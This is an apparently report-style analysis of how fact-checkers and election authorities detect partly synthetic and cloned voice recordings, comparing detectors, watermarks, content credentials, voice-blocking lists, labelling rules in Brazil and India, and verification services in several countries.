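A partial fake is a genuine recording in which someone has replaced a few words with synthetic speech. Most of the clip is real, so comparing the voice with known samples may show a match. A detector also has little synthetic speech to analyze, since a half-second word fills only an eighth of a four-second excerpt.

Early collections of partial fakes had crude joins, and detectors could score well by finding them. Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) built *HQ-MPSD*, a collection of 350.8 hours of genuine, fully synthetic and partly synthetic speech with much less obvious joins. They matched the loudness of the real and cloned speech, placed the joins between words, and added background noise and echo. Two detectors trained on an older collection had equal error rates (EERs) of 51% and 57% on the English part.

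They also trained new detectors on English partial fakes and tested them in all eight languages. The table shows the EERs for TDAM, which looks for sudden changes within a clip, and for a detector that uses XLS-R features.

| Language | TDAM | XLS-R detector |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| Italian | 27.49% | 44.32% |
| Spanish | 28.88% | 43.19% |
| French | 29.47% | 42.91% |
| Portuguese | 30.72% | 41.03% |
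| Dutch | 32.57% | 41.87% |
| German | 32.65% | 42.03% |
| Polish | 36.13% | 43.89% |

XLS-R largely overcame changes of language in tests on fully synthetic speech, but not here. A simpler detector that used a coarse description of the sound did better in most of the new languages, with EERs of 22% to 31%. The researchers suggest that the XLS-R detector became too specialised in English during training. All eight languages are European in origin, and the genuine speech came from audiobooks, so error rates for a Hausa radio interview or a Nepali voice note remain unknown.

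Small edits that change a speaker's meaning are especially hard to detect. In the Brazilian test, DF-Arena-1B detected only 9.5% of them, partly because of its four-second limit. When the researchers ran it on overlapping four-second pieces of the whole recording, it detected 16% of these edits, compared with 76% of clips in which a quarter of the words were synthetic.

Testing a recording piece by piece also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine four-second pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of the five pieces in 41% of genuine 20-second clips. For a partial fake of a public speech, finding the original recording is much more reliable.

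### What a fact-checker can do

The easiest remedy is usually to ask for the earliest available copy, which avoids the errors that re-recording adds. Fact-checkers can ask people to forward the voice note itself rather than play it into another phone or record the screen. This works only if someone in the chain still has the file and is willing to share it.

When the usual traces of cloning are gone, comparing a clip with verified recordings of the supposed speaker can still help, if there are enough of them with similar sound quality. For a disputed phone call, a phone interview could serve. Some evidence, such as speech rhythm and grammar, can also survive poor sound quality. In a case that Wojciak and anlen describe, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used both to help confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic. This kind of analysis requires a linguist who knows the speaker's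 dialect.

Training detectors on noisy, compressed or re-recorded speech is mostly a job for developers, who need realistic examples from the apps and languages that fact-checkers deal with. A newsroom that tests a detector on a politician's genuine speeches can first put them through the same steps as the disputed clip, such as WhatsApp, a loudspeaker and a second phone. Doing the same with clips already proven to be synthetic would also show how many fakes the detector misses. The results are only as good as the newsroom's knowledge of the clip's route, which may be impossible to reconstruct for a voice note that has passed through several private groups.

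## Do watermarks, content credentials, labels and voice blocks help?

Detectors look for traces that cloning software leaves by accident, and forwarding a recording a few times can destroy them. Software makers and campaigns can add information about a recording's origin, as a hidden watermark, a signed record or a label. Companies can also refuse to clone certain voices. All these measures depend on cooperation, and a forger can usually find a tool whose maker doesn't take part.

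| Measure | If the check is positive | If the check is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Software that adds this mark probably produced or processed the clip | Shows almost nothing, because many tools add no mark and editing can remove one |
| Content credentials | The named signer vouched for this exact file | Shows almost nothing, because most recordings have none |
| Company classifier | That company's software probably made the clip | Another company's software may have made it |
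| Label | The publisher admits using AI | Shows nothing about an anonymous clip |

None of these checks can establish whether a recording is false. A watermark in one of Imran Khan's approved speeches from prison would have correctly shown that the voice was AI-generated, even though he had approved the speech. A genuine recording of a politician lying would correctly have no watermark.

### How well do watermarks survive?

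An audio watermark is a signal too faint to hear that matching software can detect. AudioSeal, a free system from Meta, uses one neural network to add the signal to finished speech and another to look for it. Other methods add the watermark while a speech model generates the audio.

*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tests a new watermarking method on two speech models, CosyVoice3 and Spark-TTS. Unmarked audio would score 2 or higher only 1% of the time. An existing method scored 9.2 on Spark-TTS but only 1.6 on CosyVoice3, too low to count as a detection. The new method scored about 18 and 14. A watermark that works well with one speech model may therefore be nearly useless with another.

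Small edits can also defeat a watermark. *AudioNoisePrints* (2026) found that MP3 compression did not affect detection, but that AudioSeal failed completely after a 1% change of speed, which few listeners would notice. The paper's own method was about 97% to 98% accurate and was much more robust to speed changes and cropping. It was less accurate with added echo, which is a concern for re-recorded leaks.

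*SSTMark* (2026) reports results for the AudioSeal watermark after nine kinds of compression. The researchers first set the detector so that it wrongly found a watermark in either 1% or 0.1% of clean, unmarked speech, and kept that setting throughout.

| Kinds of compression | Marks found, 1% false alarms | Marks found, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.7–100% | 90.2–100% |
| Two | About 32% | About 9% |
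| Two | 0–0.1% | 0% |
| Average of all nine | 62.6% | 56.1% |

Most kinds of compression left the mark almost intact and the others largely destroyed it, so the average is a poor guide. Neural codecs probably caused most of the failures. *CRAW* (2026) reports that these codecs and noise-removal programs significantly degrade existing watermarks. WhatsApp uses Opus, a conventional codec, so a mark may survive ordinary forwarding. But a forger could damage the mark by running the clip through a noise remover first, without knowing how the watermark works. A fact-checker who cleans up a noisy clip before testing it might also remove the mark by accident.

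ElevenLabs has begun adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its audio. It started with speech generated by free users and planned to cover all its audio within weeks. ElevenLabs says the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and file conversion. Independent detection rates for each edit would make this claim easier to judge, because AudioSeal also works very well but fails after certain edits.

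Even a durable mark would identify only some fakes. If a newsroom tested 1,000 clips, 50 might be synthetic, and 20 of those might come from a tool that adds a mark. At AudioSeal's average rates for compressed audio, a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate would find about 13 of the 20 marks and wrongly report a mark in about 10 of the other 980 clips. At a 0.1% rate, it would find 11 and wrongly report one. The stricter setting is better for a newsroom, but it would still miss 39 of the 50 synthetic clips, including the 30 that never had a mark.

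Anyone with a free watermarking program can also add its mark to a genuine recording, which would help a politician dismiss a real leak as AI-generated. A watermark is better evidence when its owner controls who can add it.

### Does a watermark work in Hausa?

Watermark software looks for a signal that other software added, so it does not need to recognise words or accents. In principle it should work as well in Hausa as in English, unlike detectors whose scores shift from one language to another. This still needs testing, because AudioSeal's detector is a trained neural network, and unfamiliar speech sounds or poor microphones might affect it. Researchers could test this cheaply by generating a few hundred marked clips in each language, sending them through WhatsApp and counting the marks that survive.

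The bigger problem is that these safeguards don't cover every voice tool. ElevenLabs' v3 model does not list Yoruba or Igbo, so a forger working in either language has good reason to try a freely downloadable model such as OmniVoice.

People who run a model on their own computers can leave out any separate program that watermarks the finished speech. They can also change the settings that some methods use to add a watermark during generation. Developers could try to train the watermark into the model itself, which would be harder to undo, but older copies without it would still circulate.

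### Tools that recognise one company's audio

ElevenLabs has offered a free AI Speech Classifier since 2023. Its newer tool, described in *Audio detector*, looks for a watermark first and uses the classifier if it finds none. The classifier predicts from the sound whether ElevenLabs generated the clip, so its positive results are weaker evidence than a watermark. A negative result from both checks suggests only that ElevenLabs did not generate the clip, but fact-checkers in Ghana and Maharashtra needed to know whether any AI tool had produced the disputed voices.

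*SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a similar tool from Google, a portal that looks for SynthID marks in content made with Google's AI. Google later made the check widely available in its Gemini chatbot, the Chrome browser and Google Search, according to the EBU, an association of European public broadcasters. This helps newsrooms that cannot afford a detector. But they may have to try one company's tool after another, and none of these tools would detect a clip made with a model that doesn't mark its output.

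A company's private records could be more useful than its public tools. ElevenLabs says in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that it designed its systems to trace generated audio to the account that created it. A matching account record would be far better evidence than a detector's score, even if the forger had signed up under a false name. But fact-checkers cannot search those records themselves and would need the company's help.

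### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. A recording app or publisher calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone replaces a word in the recording, the code no longer matches, unless the editing software records the change and signs the new version.

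A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a person spoke the words. For example, a phone could correctly sign a recording it made of a cloned voice playing through a loudspeaker.

The signed record also has to stay attached to the audio when people share it. Re-recording creates a new file with no link to the original, and an app that recompresses a clip breaks the match between the record and the audio unless it signs the new copy. It is unclear whether WhatsApp kept content credentials on audio in 2026. A newsroom can check by sending a signed audio file from one phone to another and inspecting the copy that arrives. Some phones, such as Google's Pixel 10, sign the photographs they take, but this does not help verify a leaked call.

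### Brazil's list of blocked voices

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, tried to prevent voice clones from being made. ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Anthropic joined its programme against disinformation on 16 July 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026). On 3 August the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, signed a memorandum with ElevenLabs, the company's first with a national electoral authority. It runs until the end of December.

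When a customer uploads a voice sample for cloning, ElevenLabs compares it with a database of protected voices and blocks the clone if the similarity is above a set limit. Like a detector's threshold, this limit is a compromise. A strict limit would block customers who merely sound like a candidate, while a loose one might let through a noisy or altered sample of the candidate's real voice.

ElevenLabs already kept a list of this kind, called No Go Voices, for politicians and celebrities. João Paulo Rio Branco, who heads the company's public-sector partnerships, said that under the agreement the TSE could add candidates for president or governor, Supreme Court judges and any other political figure it considered vulnerable. The list can also include electoral court staff. The court has to submit a formal request explaining why the protection is necessary, according to Terra's *TSE firma acordo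 com empresa de IA para impedir clonagem de voz* (2026).

At least one regional court invited candidates to take part. Só Notícias' *Candidatos a governador em Mato Grosso podem aderir à iniciativa do TRE* (2026) reports that candidates for governor of Mato Grosso could register voluntarily by supplying a voice sample that met the platform's technical requirements. Candidates for the state legislature may need a block more, because they are less well known than candidates for governor and have fewer journalists to investigate a fake.

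ElevenLabs has a second safeguard, Voice Captcha, for voices that are not on the list. A customer who wants to clone a voice has to read a randomly generated text aloud, and the software checks that the reader's voice matches the uploaded sample. This should stop someone from cloning a voice with only a radio interview. But a forger who already had a clone from another tool might pass the check by using it to read the text, if ElevenLabs didn't detect that the reading was synthetic.

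Such checks can also stop legitimate uses. Khan could hardly have read a text into ElevenLabs' website from prison to authorise his party's AI speeches. Brazil's court had less reason to worry about this, because its deepfake ban applies even with consent.

The memorandum applies only to ElevenLabs' own platform. If a false clip shows signs of having been made there, the company has to help the court verify its origin. Terra notes that the company cannot remove or investigate audio made with anyone else's tools. A customer it blocks can switch to a downloadable model that covers Portuguese.

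No known figures show how many clones the list stopped. ElevenLabs updated its statement on elections on 5 October, the day after the first round, but did not say how many attempts it had blocked. Even a count would not show how many blocked customers used another service instead. The list would also not have stopped the poll-worker message, which was probably in a real voice, or the invented voters on TikTok, whose voices were not copied from real people.

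A separate scheme covers clips that people have already uploaded. Diarra (2026), in *Brazil*, reports that the court and Google launched a campaign on 26 August to have candidates register with Likeness ID, YouTube's tool for detecting deepfakes. The tool cannot find voice notes in WhatsApp groups.

### Brazil's duty to label

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) keeps a 2024 requirement that campaigns say explicitly and prominently when they have used AI to create or alter material, and name the technology. In audio, this notice goes at the beginning. The resolution adds a requirement that platforms selling political promotion give advertisers a field for declaring AI use.

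From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the court bans new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Platforms must remove such content immediately, on their own initiative or on a judge's order. The judges approved the restrictions unanimously on 2 March, according to Richter's *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026).

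This ban suits fake withdrawal announcements like the Macri video in Argentina, because a judge can order removal without deciding whether the announcement is true. But someone still has to show that the content is synthetic, which is often the hardest part with audio. The poll-worker message appeared within the 72-hour period, but the ban would not have covered a real recording of Gustavo Gayer.

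The court also tried to make that proof easier. If manipulation is technically difficult to prove and the burden on the person complaining would be excessive, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the accused, who must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. This is reasonable for a campaign that made an advert and has the project files, but riskier for someone who has posted a genuine leak. A politician who falsely calls the leak AI-generated could ask a judge to make the person who posted it prove it is real, even though that person may not have the original file or know who recorded it.

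The rules leave a large gap because they exempt messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups, where audio often spreads. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, but it also means a cloned voice note passed between family groups needs no label under the election rules, though other laws may still apply. It doesn't cover a campaign that posts a clone publicly. The TSE can treat a deepfake intended to help or harm a candidate as an abuse of power, and the penalty can include loss of the candidate's registration or elected office.

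Compliance in 2026 seems to have been poor. About 60% of the AI election posts that Lupa examined had no notice, but that figure includes posts by ordinary users as well as campaigns and does not separate out audio.

Campaigns had reason to be unsure what the rules allowed. According to Coutinho's *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (2026), TSE judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques said in June that candidates could use a friendly avatar if voters knew AI was involved. But an avatar that looks and sounds like the candidate could fit the court's broad definition of a deepfake. On 1 September, with the campaign already under way, the court was considering how to apply its deepfake ban. More than 50 cases could depend on the decision, including some over videos simulating political endorsements and reports of opinion polls that did not exist, according to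 Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

### India's audio notice

India amended its IT Rules in 2026 to strengthen the requirements for labelling and tracing synthetic content, as Seth (2026) notes in *When your voice is no longer proof*. The amendments, issued in February, require online services that let people create or share synthetic audio to put a prominent audio notice at the start of the recording. Where technically feasible, the services must also embed permanent metadata or another record of origin. The labelling duty falls mainly on the services, whereas in Brazil it falls on whoever is responsible for the campaign material.

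There are no known figures on how often services in India comply with the audio requirement. The requirement is also easy to defeat. Someone can cut off the first few seconds of a clip and forward the rest, and later listeners won't know there was a notice. Re-recording the clip on a second phone removes the metadata. A watermark that runs through the whole clip is more likely to survive a cut, although AudioSeal's results after cropping were poor.

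Labels still help campaigns that want to be honest, such as those that phone Indian voters in a representative's cloned voice. If the call opens with a notice that the voice is cloned, voters don't need software to find out.

### Signing genuine recordings

A party or election body could sign its announcements with content credentials. Voters could then check whether a recording of a candidate withdrawing, or of an official changing the voting hours, came from that organisation. Signed files would have been useful to Khan's party because a forger who copies a caption still cannot copy a valid signature onto different audio.

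In 2023 Microsoft announced a service that would let political campaigns sign their media, but no party or election body in the cases from Africa, South Asia and Latin America is known to have signed its recordings. Signing would work best if an organisation signed every official statement, because otherwise a missing signature might only mean that somebody forgot. Voters would also need a simple way to check the file, and a copy that still had its credentials after being sent through a messaging app.

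Signatures can do little about supposed leaks. Nobody would expect Peter Obi to have signed a private phone call, so the lack of a signature on the Oyedepo recording doesn't show whether it is real. For public speeches, parties can get much of the benefit more easily by posting complete, dated recordings, like those that exposed the altered clips of Sohail Afridi and Narendra Modi.

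## Who checks suspicious recordings, and how fast?

Most disputed recordings carry no signature or watermark, so somebody has to check them. In India a specialist unit checks them for the public, while WITNESS puts newsrooms in touch with forensic experts. Nigerian newsrooms share the work, and South Africans can complain to a platform called Real411. Many of the best-known clips appeared within two days of a vote, but it is unclear how long any of the four usually takes to answer.

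### India's three-tool rule

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened in March 2024, less than a month before India began voting. Anyone can send a suspicious audio or video file to the unit's WhatsApp number. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detectors, some free and some supplied by partners. If at least three indicate AI, staff ask outside forensic and detection specialists to analyze the file, according to Raina, who heads the unit. The unit then publishes a report and sends a copy to the person who submitted the file.

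The unit decides only whether a file is synthetic. Twelve partner media organisations check the claim itself and help with translation. The unit also reports misuse to ElevenLabs, which has banned several users for generating voices to spread misinformation.

The three-tool rule protects better against false alarms than against missed fakes. Suppose the unit runs five detectors with independent errors, each of which flags 60% of synthetic clips and 10% of genuine ones. At least three would flag 68% of the synthetic clips and under 1% of the genuine ones, sending those clips to an expert. If an unfamiliar language lowered each detector's catch rate to 40%, only 32% of synthetic clips would reach an expert. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so more genuine clips would reach an expert than in this example.

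The rule also favours clips on which the software tools already agree. An expert would be more useful for clips like the Patole one from Maharashtra, where the tools found little evidence of manipulation but the voice sounded wrong.

### Forensic experts on call

WITNESS has run its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups submit clips, which WITNESS passes to specialists in media forensics. In *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS promises "timely and in-depth analysis" when a clip could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. A false recording of a council candidate may therefore have to compete for analysis with material from a war.

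Some specialists also declined cases when a recording's quality was too low for a reliable result, anlen and Wojciak report. One example was a video that purportedly showed the Philippine president snorting cocaine. Declining is better than guessing, but it leaves the newsroom with no expert opinion to publish.

On 24 September 2026, ten days before the first round of Brazil's election, WITNESS announced its first regional branch. WITNESS's *News and Events* describes a team of Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts. The team's main advantage is probably that its members speak the language, since foreign specialists on earlier cases had to rely on software when they could not understand the speaker. No known figures show how many clips the Brazilian branch received, how quickly it answered or how many it left undecided.

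### Nigeria's shared newsrooms

The Nigeria Fact-checkers' Coalition had twelve member news and research organisations during the 2023 election, according to the Reuters Institute (2023), a journalism research centre in Oxford. Members monitored speeches and social media, took tips from the public on WhatsApp, Twitter and Instagram, and published some checks while candidates were still speaking at debates and town halls.

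TheCable translated its fact-checks into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, recorded them as audio and arranged for radio stations to air them. Broadcasting corrections is especially useful against false recordings, because people who heard a clip on a phone may never read a correction on a website.

The coalition had no donor, so Africa Check, FactCheckHub and Dubawa paid for its activities themselves. Britain's foreign ministry largely funded the separate election project at the Centre for Democracy and Development, where 12 to 20 journalists worked round the clock. If the ministry had cut that funding, the coalition could have lost one of its larger teams.

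Sharing work does not automatically produce independent evidence. Two members, TheCable and the Centre for Democracy and Development, ran the Atiku recording through the same unsuitable face scanner. They would have learned more if one had searched for the source speeches while the other tested the voice.

### South Africa's complaints platform

Real411 takes complaints in all eleven official languages, according to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026). A committee first checks whether a complaint falls within its remit, and a sub-committee then decides what to do, as SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026) explains. If the complaint goes to the Electoral Commission, the commission can publish a correction, refer the case to the Electoral Court or ask a platform to act. The platform then applies its own policies. A false clip could therefore need four decisions before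 anyone removes it.

The commission gazetted a disinformation code on 4 September 2026, two months before the local elections. The code applied until the results were declared, according to the Electoral Commission (2026). Parties and candidates had to label AI-generated content and correct false information within 36 hours of becoming aware of it. They also had 36 hours to report online disinformation to Real411, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). The code did not cover anonymous forgers unless they worked for a party or candidate.

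The published complaint totals seem to contradict each other. Patel (2026) reported over 700 complaints on 20 October in *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints*, but the commission reported only 34 on 3 November. The 34 cannot be a running total, because Real411 received 184 complaints between 31 July and 31 August, according to Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*.

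The smaller number, 34 complaints, most likely covers about a day. allAfrica's *Over 1.3 Million Cast Special Votes As IEC Warns Against Misinformation* (2026) reports that at the same briefing the commission described what it had seen over "the past 24 hours". If the 700 complaints also date from 31 July onward, Real411 had been receiving about ten a day since the end of August, so 34 on the eve of the main vote is plausible. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) repeated the figure two days later without a time frame.

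There is no known figure for the share of complaints that involved AI. Patel writes that "many" concerned misused photographs and AI-generated content, but does not separate the two. Recurring themes in August included fraudulent job adverts for the commission and unverified accusations of corruption, neither of which requires AI. Only 60% of that month's complaints were about elections.

Complaints are also a poor guide to what circulates in private. Of the 34 complaints, 20 (58.8%) concerned X and three (8.8%) concerned WhatsApp. People have to suspect a voice note is fake before they report it, and they may seldom report one from a relative. Only 18% of respondents to a commission survey said they regularly verified election information before liking or sharing it, according to allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). The commission's chairperson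 expected "ward-specific deceptions" in 2026, which journalists outside the ward would be unlikely to notice.

### Figures for the four services

In the table, "not given" means that Raina's 2024 account of the Indian unit has no figure.

| | Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Rapid Response Force | Nigerian coalition, 2023 | Real411, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | "Hundreds" of audio and video files in its first months | Six in-depth cases by 2024 | No known total | Over 700 complaints by 20 October |
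| Languages | Training videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu | Depends on the specialist | At least five at TheCable | Eleven |
| People | Staff not given | About 40 outside specialists in early 2024 | 30 to 38 journalists at three of the 12 members | No known figure |
| Funding | Not given | No known figure | No donor; three members paid | No known figure |
| Usual turnaround | Not given | No known figure | No known figure | No known figure |
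| Inconclusive answers | Not given | At least three cases, share unknown | No known figure | No known figure |

The last two rows matter most to an editor with a disputed clip on the eve of an election. Each service could fill them in with little effort by publishing the date it received each clip, the date it answered and the verdict, including "inconclusive".

Real411 may be slow. During its pilot in 2019, it had finalised fewer than half of its complaints after a month, according to SAnews. It may have become faster since then, but the 2026 instructions to the public set no deadline for a ruling.

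### Can an answer arrive before the vote?

Individual cases give a better idea of what is possible.

| Recording | Appeared | First known outside verdict or order |
|---|---|---|
| Macri video, Argentina | The evening before the vote | The same night, from an electoral tribunal |
| Atiku recording, Nigeria | 1 day before | The same day, from TheCable |
| Poll-worker message, Brazil | 2 days before | The same day, from an electoral judge |
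| Bawumia recording, Ghana | 4 days before | After 2 days, from a fact-checking coalition |
| Unnamed coordinator, Brazil | 6 days before | After 4 days, from Comprova |

All five answers came before the polls opened, but these are prominent cases that someone resolved or ruled on. Clips that a newsroom abandoned, or finished checking a week late, would not appear in such a list.

The same-day answers did not require a reliable forensic test. TheCable could hear joins in the Atiku recording, and the Brazilian judge ruled only on the accusation. Comparing someone's speech habits in detail can take a week, which would have been too late in all five cases.

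South Africa's 36-hour limit is also too long for a clip released just before voting. If a party learned at 6 p.m. on 3 November that it had posted a fake withdrawal announcement, it could wait until 6 a.m. on 5 November to correct it, after voting had ended. A shorter limit would make more sense in the final days. Brazil's electoral court recognised this when it adopted special rules for the last 72 hours.

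Britain's Electoral Commission is aiming for a much faster response. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that it is developing software to warn candidates within three hours after someone posts a significant deepfake on social media. A warning could help with clips released on polling day, such as the Marwat video in Pakistan, but only if the candidate can then reach voters. The software might never detect a voice note that stays in private WhatsApp groups.

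### What fact-checkers lack

Fact-checkers need detectors that they can afford, that give results they can interpret, and that work on local speech. When WITNESS trained journalists, it found that detectors had too little training data on local languages, accents and public figures, according to anlen and Wojciak.

Fact-checkers in better-resourced countries have trouble too. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study by the fact-checker Lupa and the university FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June. Detection tools often failed to identify them. The study was not limited to audio, but it shows that even experienced fact-checkers working in a widely spoken language cannot depend on software.

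Even with good, free detectors, newsrooms need money to keep someone on duty the night before an election. Far more fact-checking projects closed than opened in 2025.

WITNESS's TRIED benchmark is a checklist for judging whether a detector is useful in practice. It has six criteria:

1. The tool can handle real-world material, such as noisy or heavily compressed recordings.
2. It explains its results and its limitations clearly.
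3. The people it is meant for can afford it and have the skills to use it.
4. It works fairly across different groups and languages.
5. Its developers keep it working as new kinds of synthetic media appear.
6. It fits into a wider verification process and does not present its result as the final answer.

An accuracy score doesn't cover the second criterion. A face scanner could be perfectly accurate on faces and still mislead a newsroom that gave it a voice recording. The message "no face found, voice not analysed" would have been more useful to Nigerian fact-checkers than any percentage.

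The criteria can also conflict. anlen and Wojciak acknowledge that a detailed explanation of how a detector works may help forgers evade it. A newsroom also needs error rates as well as a checklist, because a tool could be cheap, clear and well maintained but still wrong about half the Hausa recordings it receives.

### Checks that needed no detector

Checkers often reached their firmest verdicts by finding the original recording, as with the false boycott videos in Pakistan and the doctored VeryDarkMan video in Nigeria. The search is quick if the politician has posted the full recording, but it can take days if nobody knows which speech the forger used.

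Local knowledge was enough to reject the Ghanaian rigging recording, and Abdullah Nahid Nigar's own posts contradicted the video of her supposed withdrawal in Bangladesh. Comprova got its best evidence on the Brazilian coordinator's story by contacting a supposed witness. Comparing several people's footage helped show that Matthew Opoku Prempeh's speech in Ghana was real.

A local reporter can start all of these checks within minutes of receiving a clip, but they are much less help with a supposed private conversation like the Obi–Oyedepo call.
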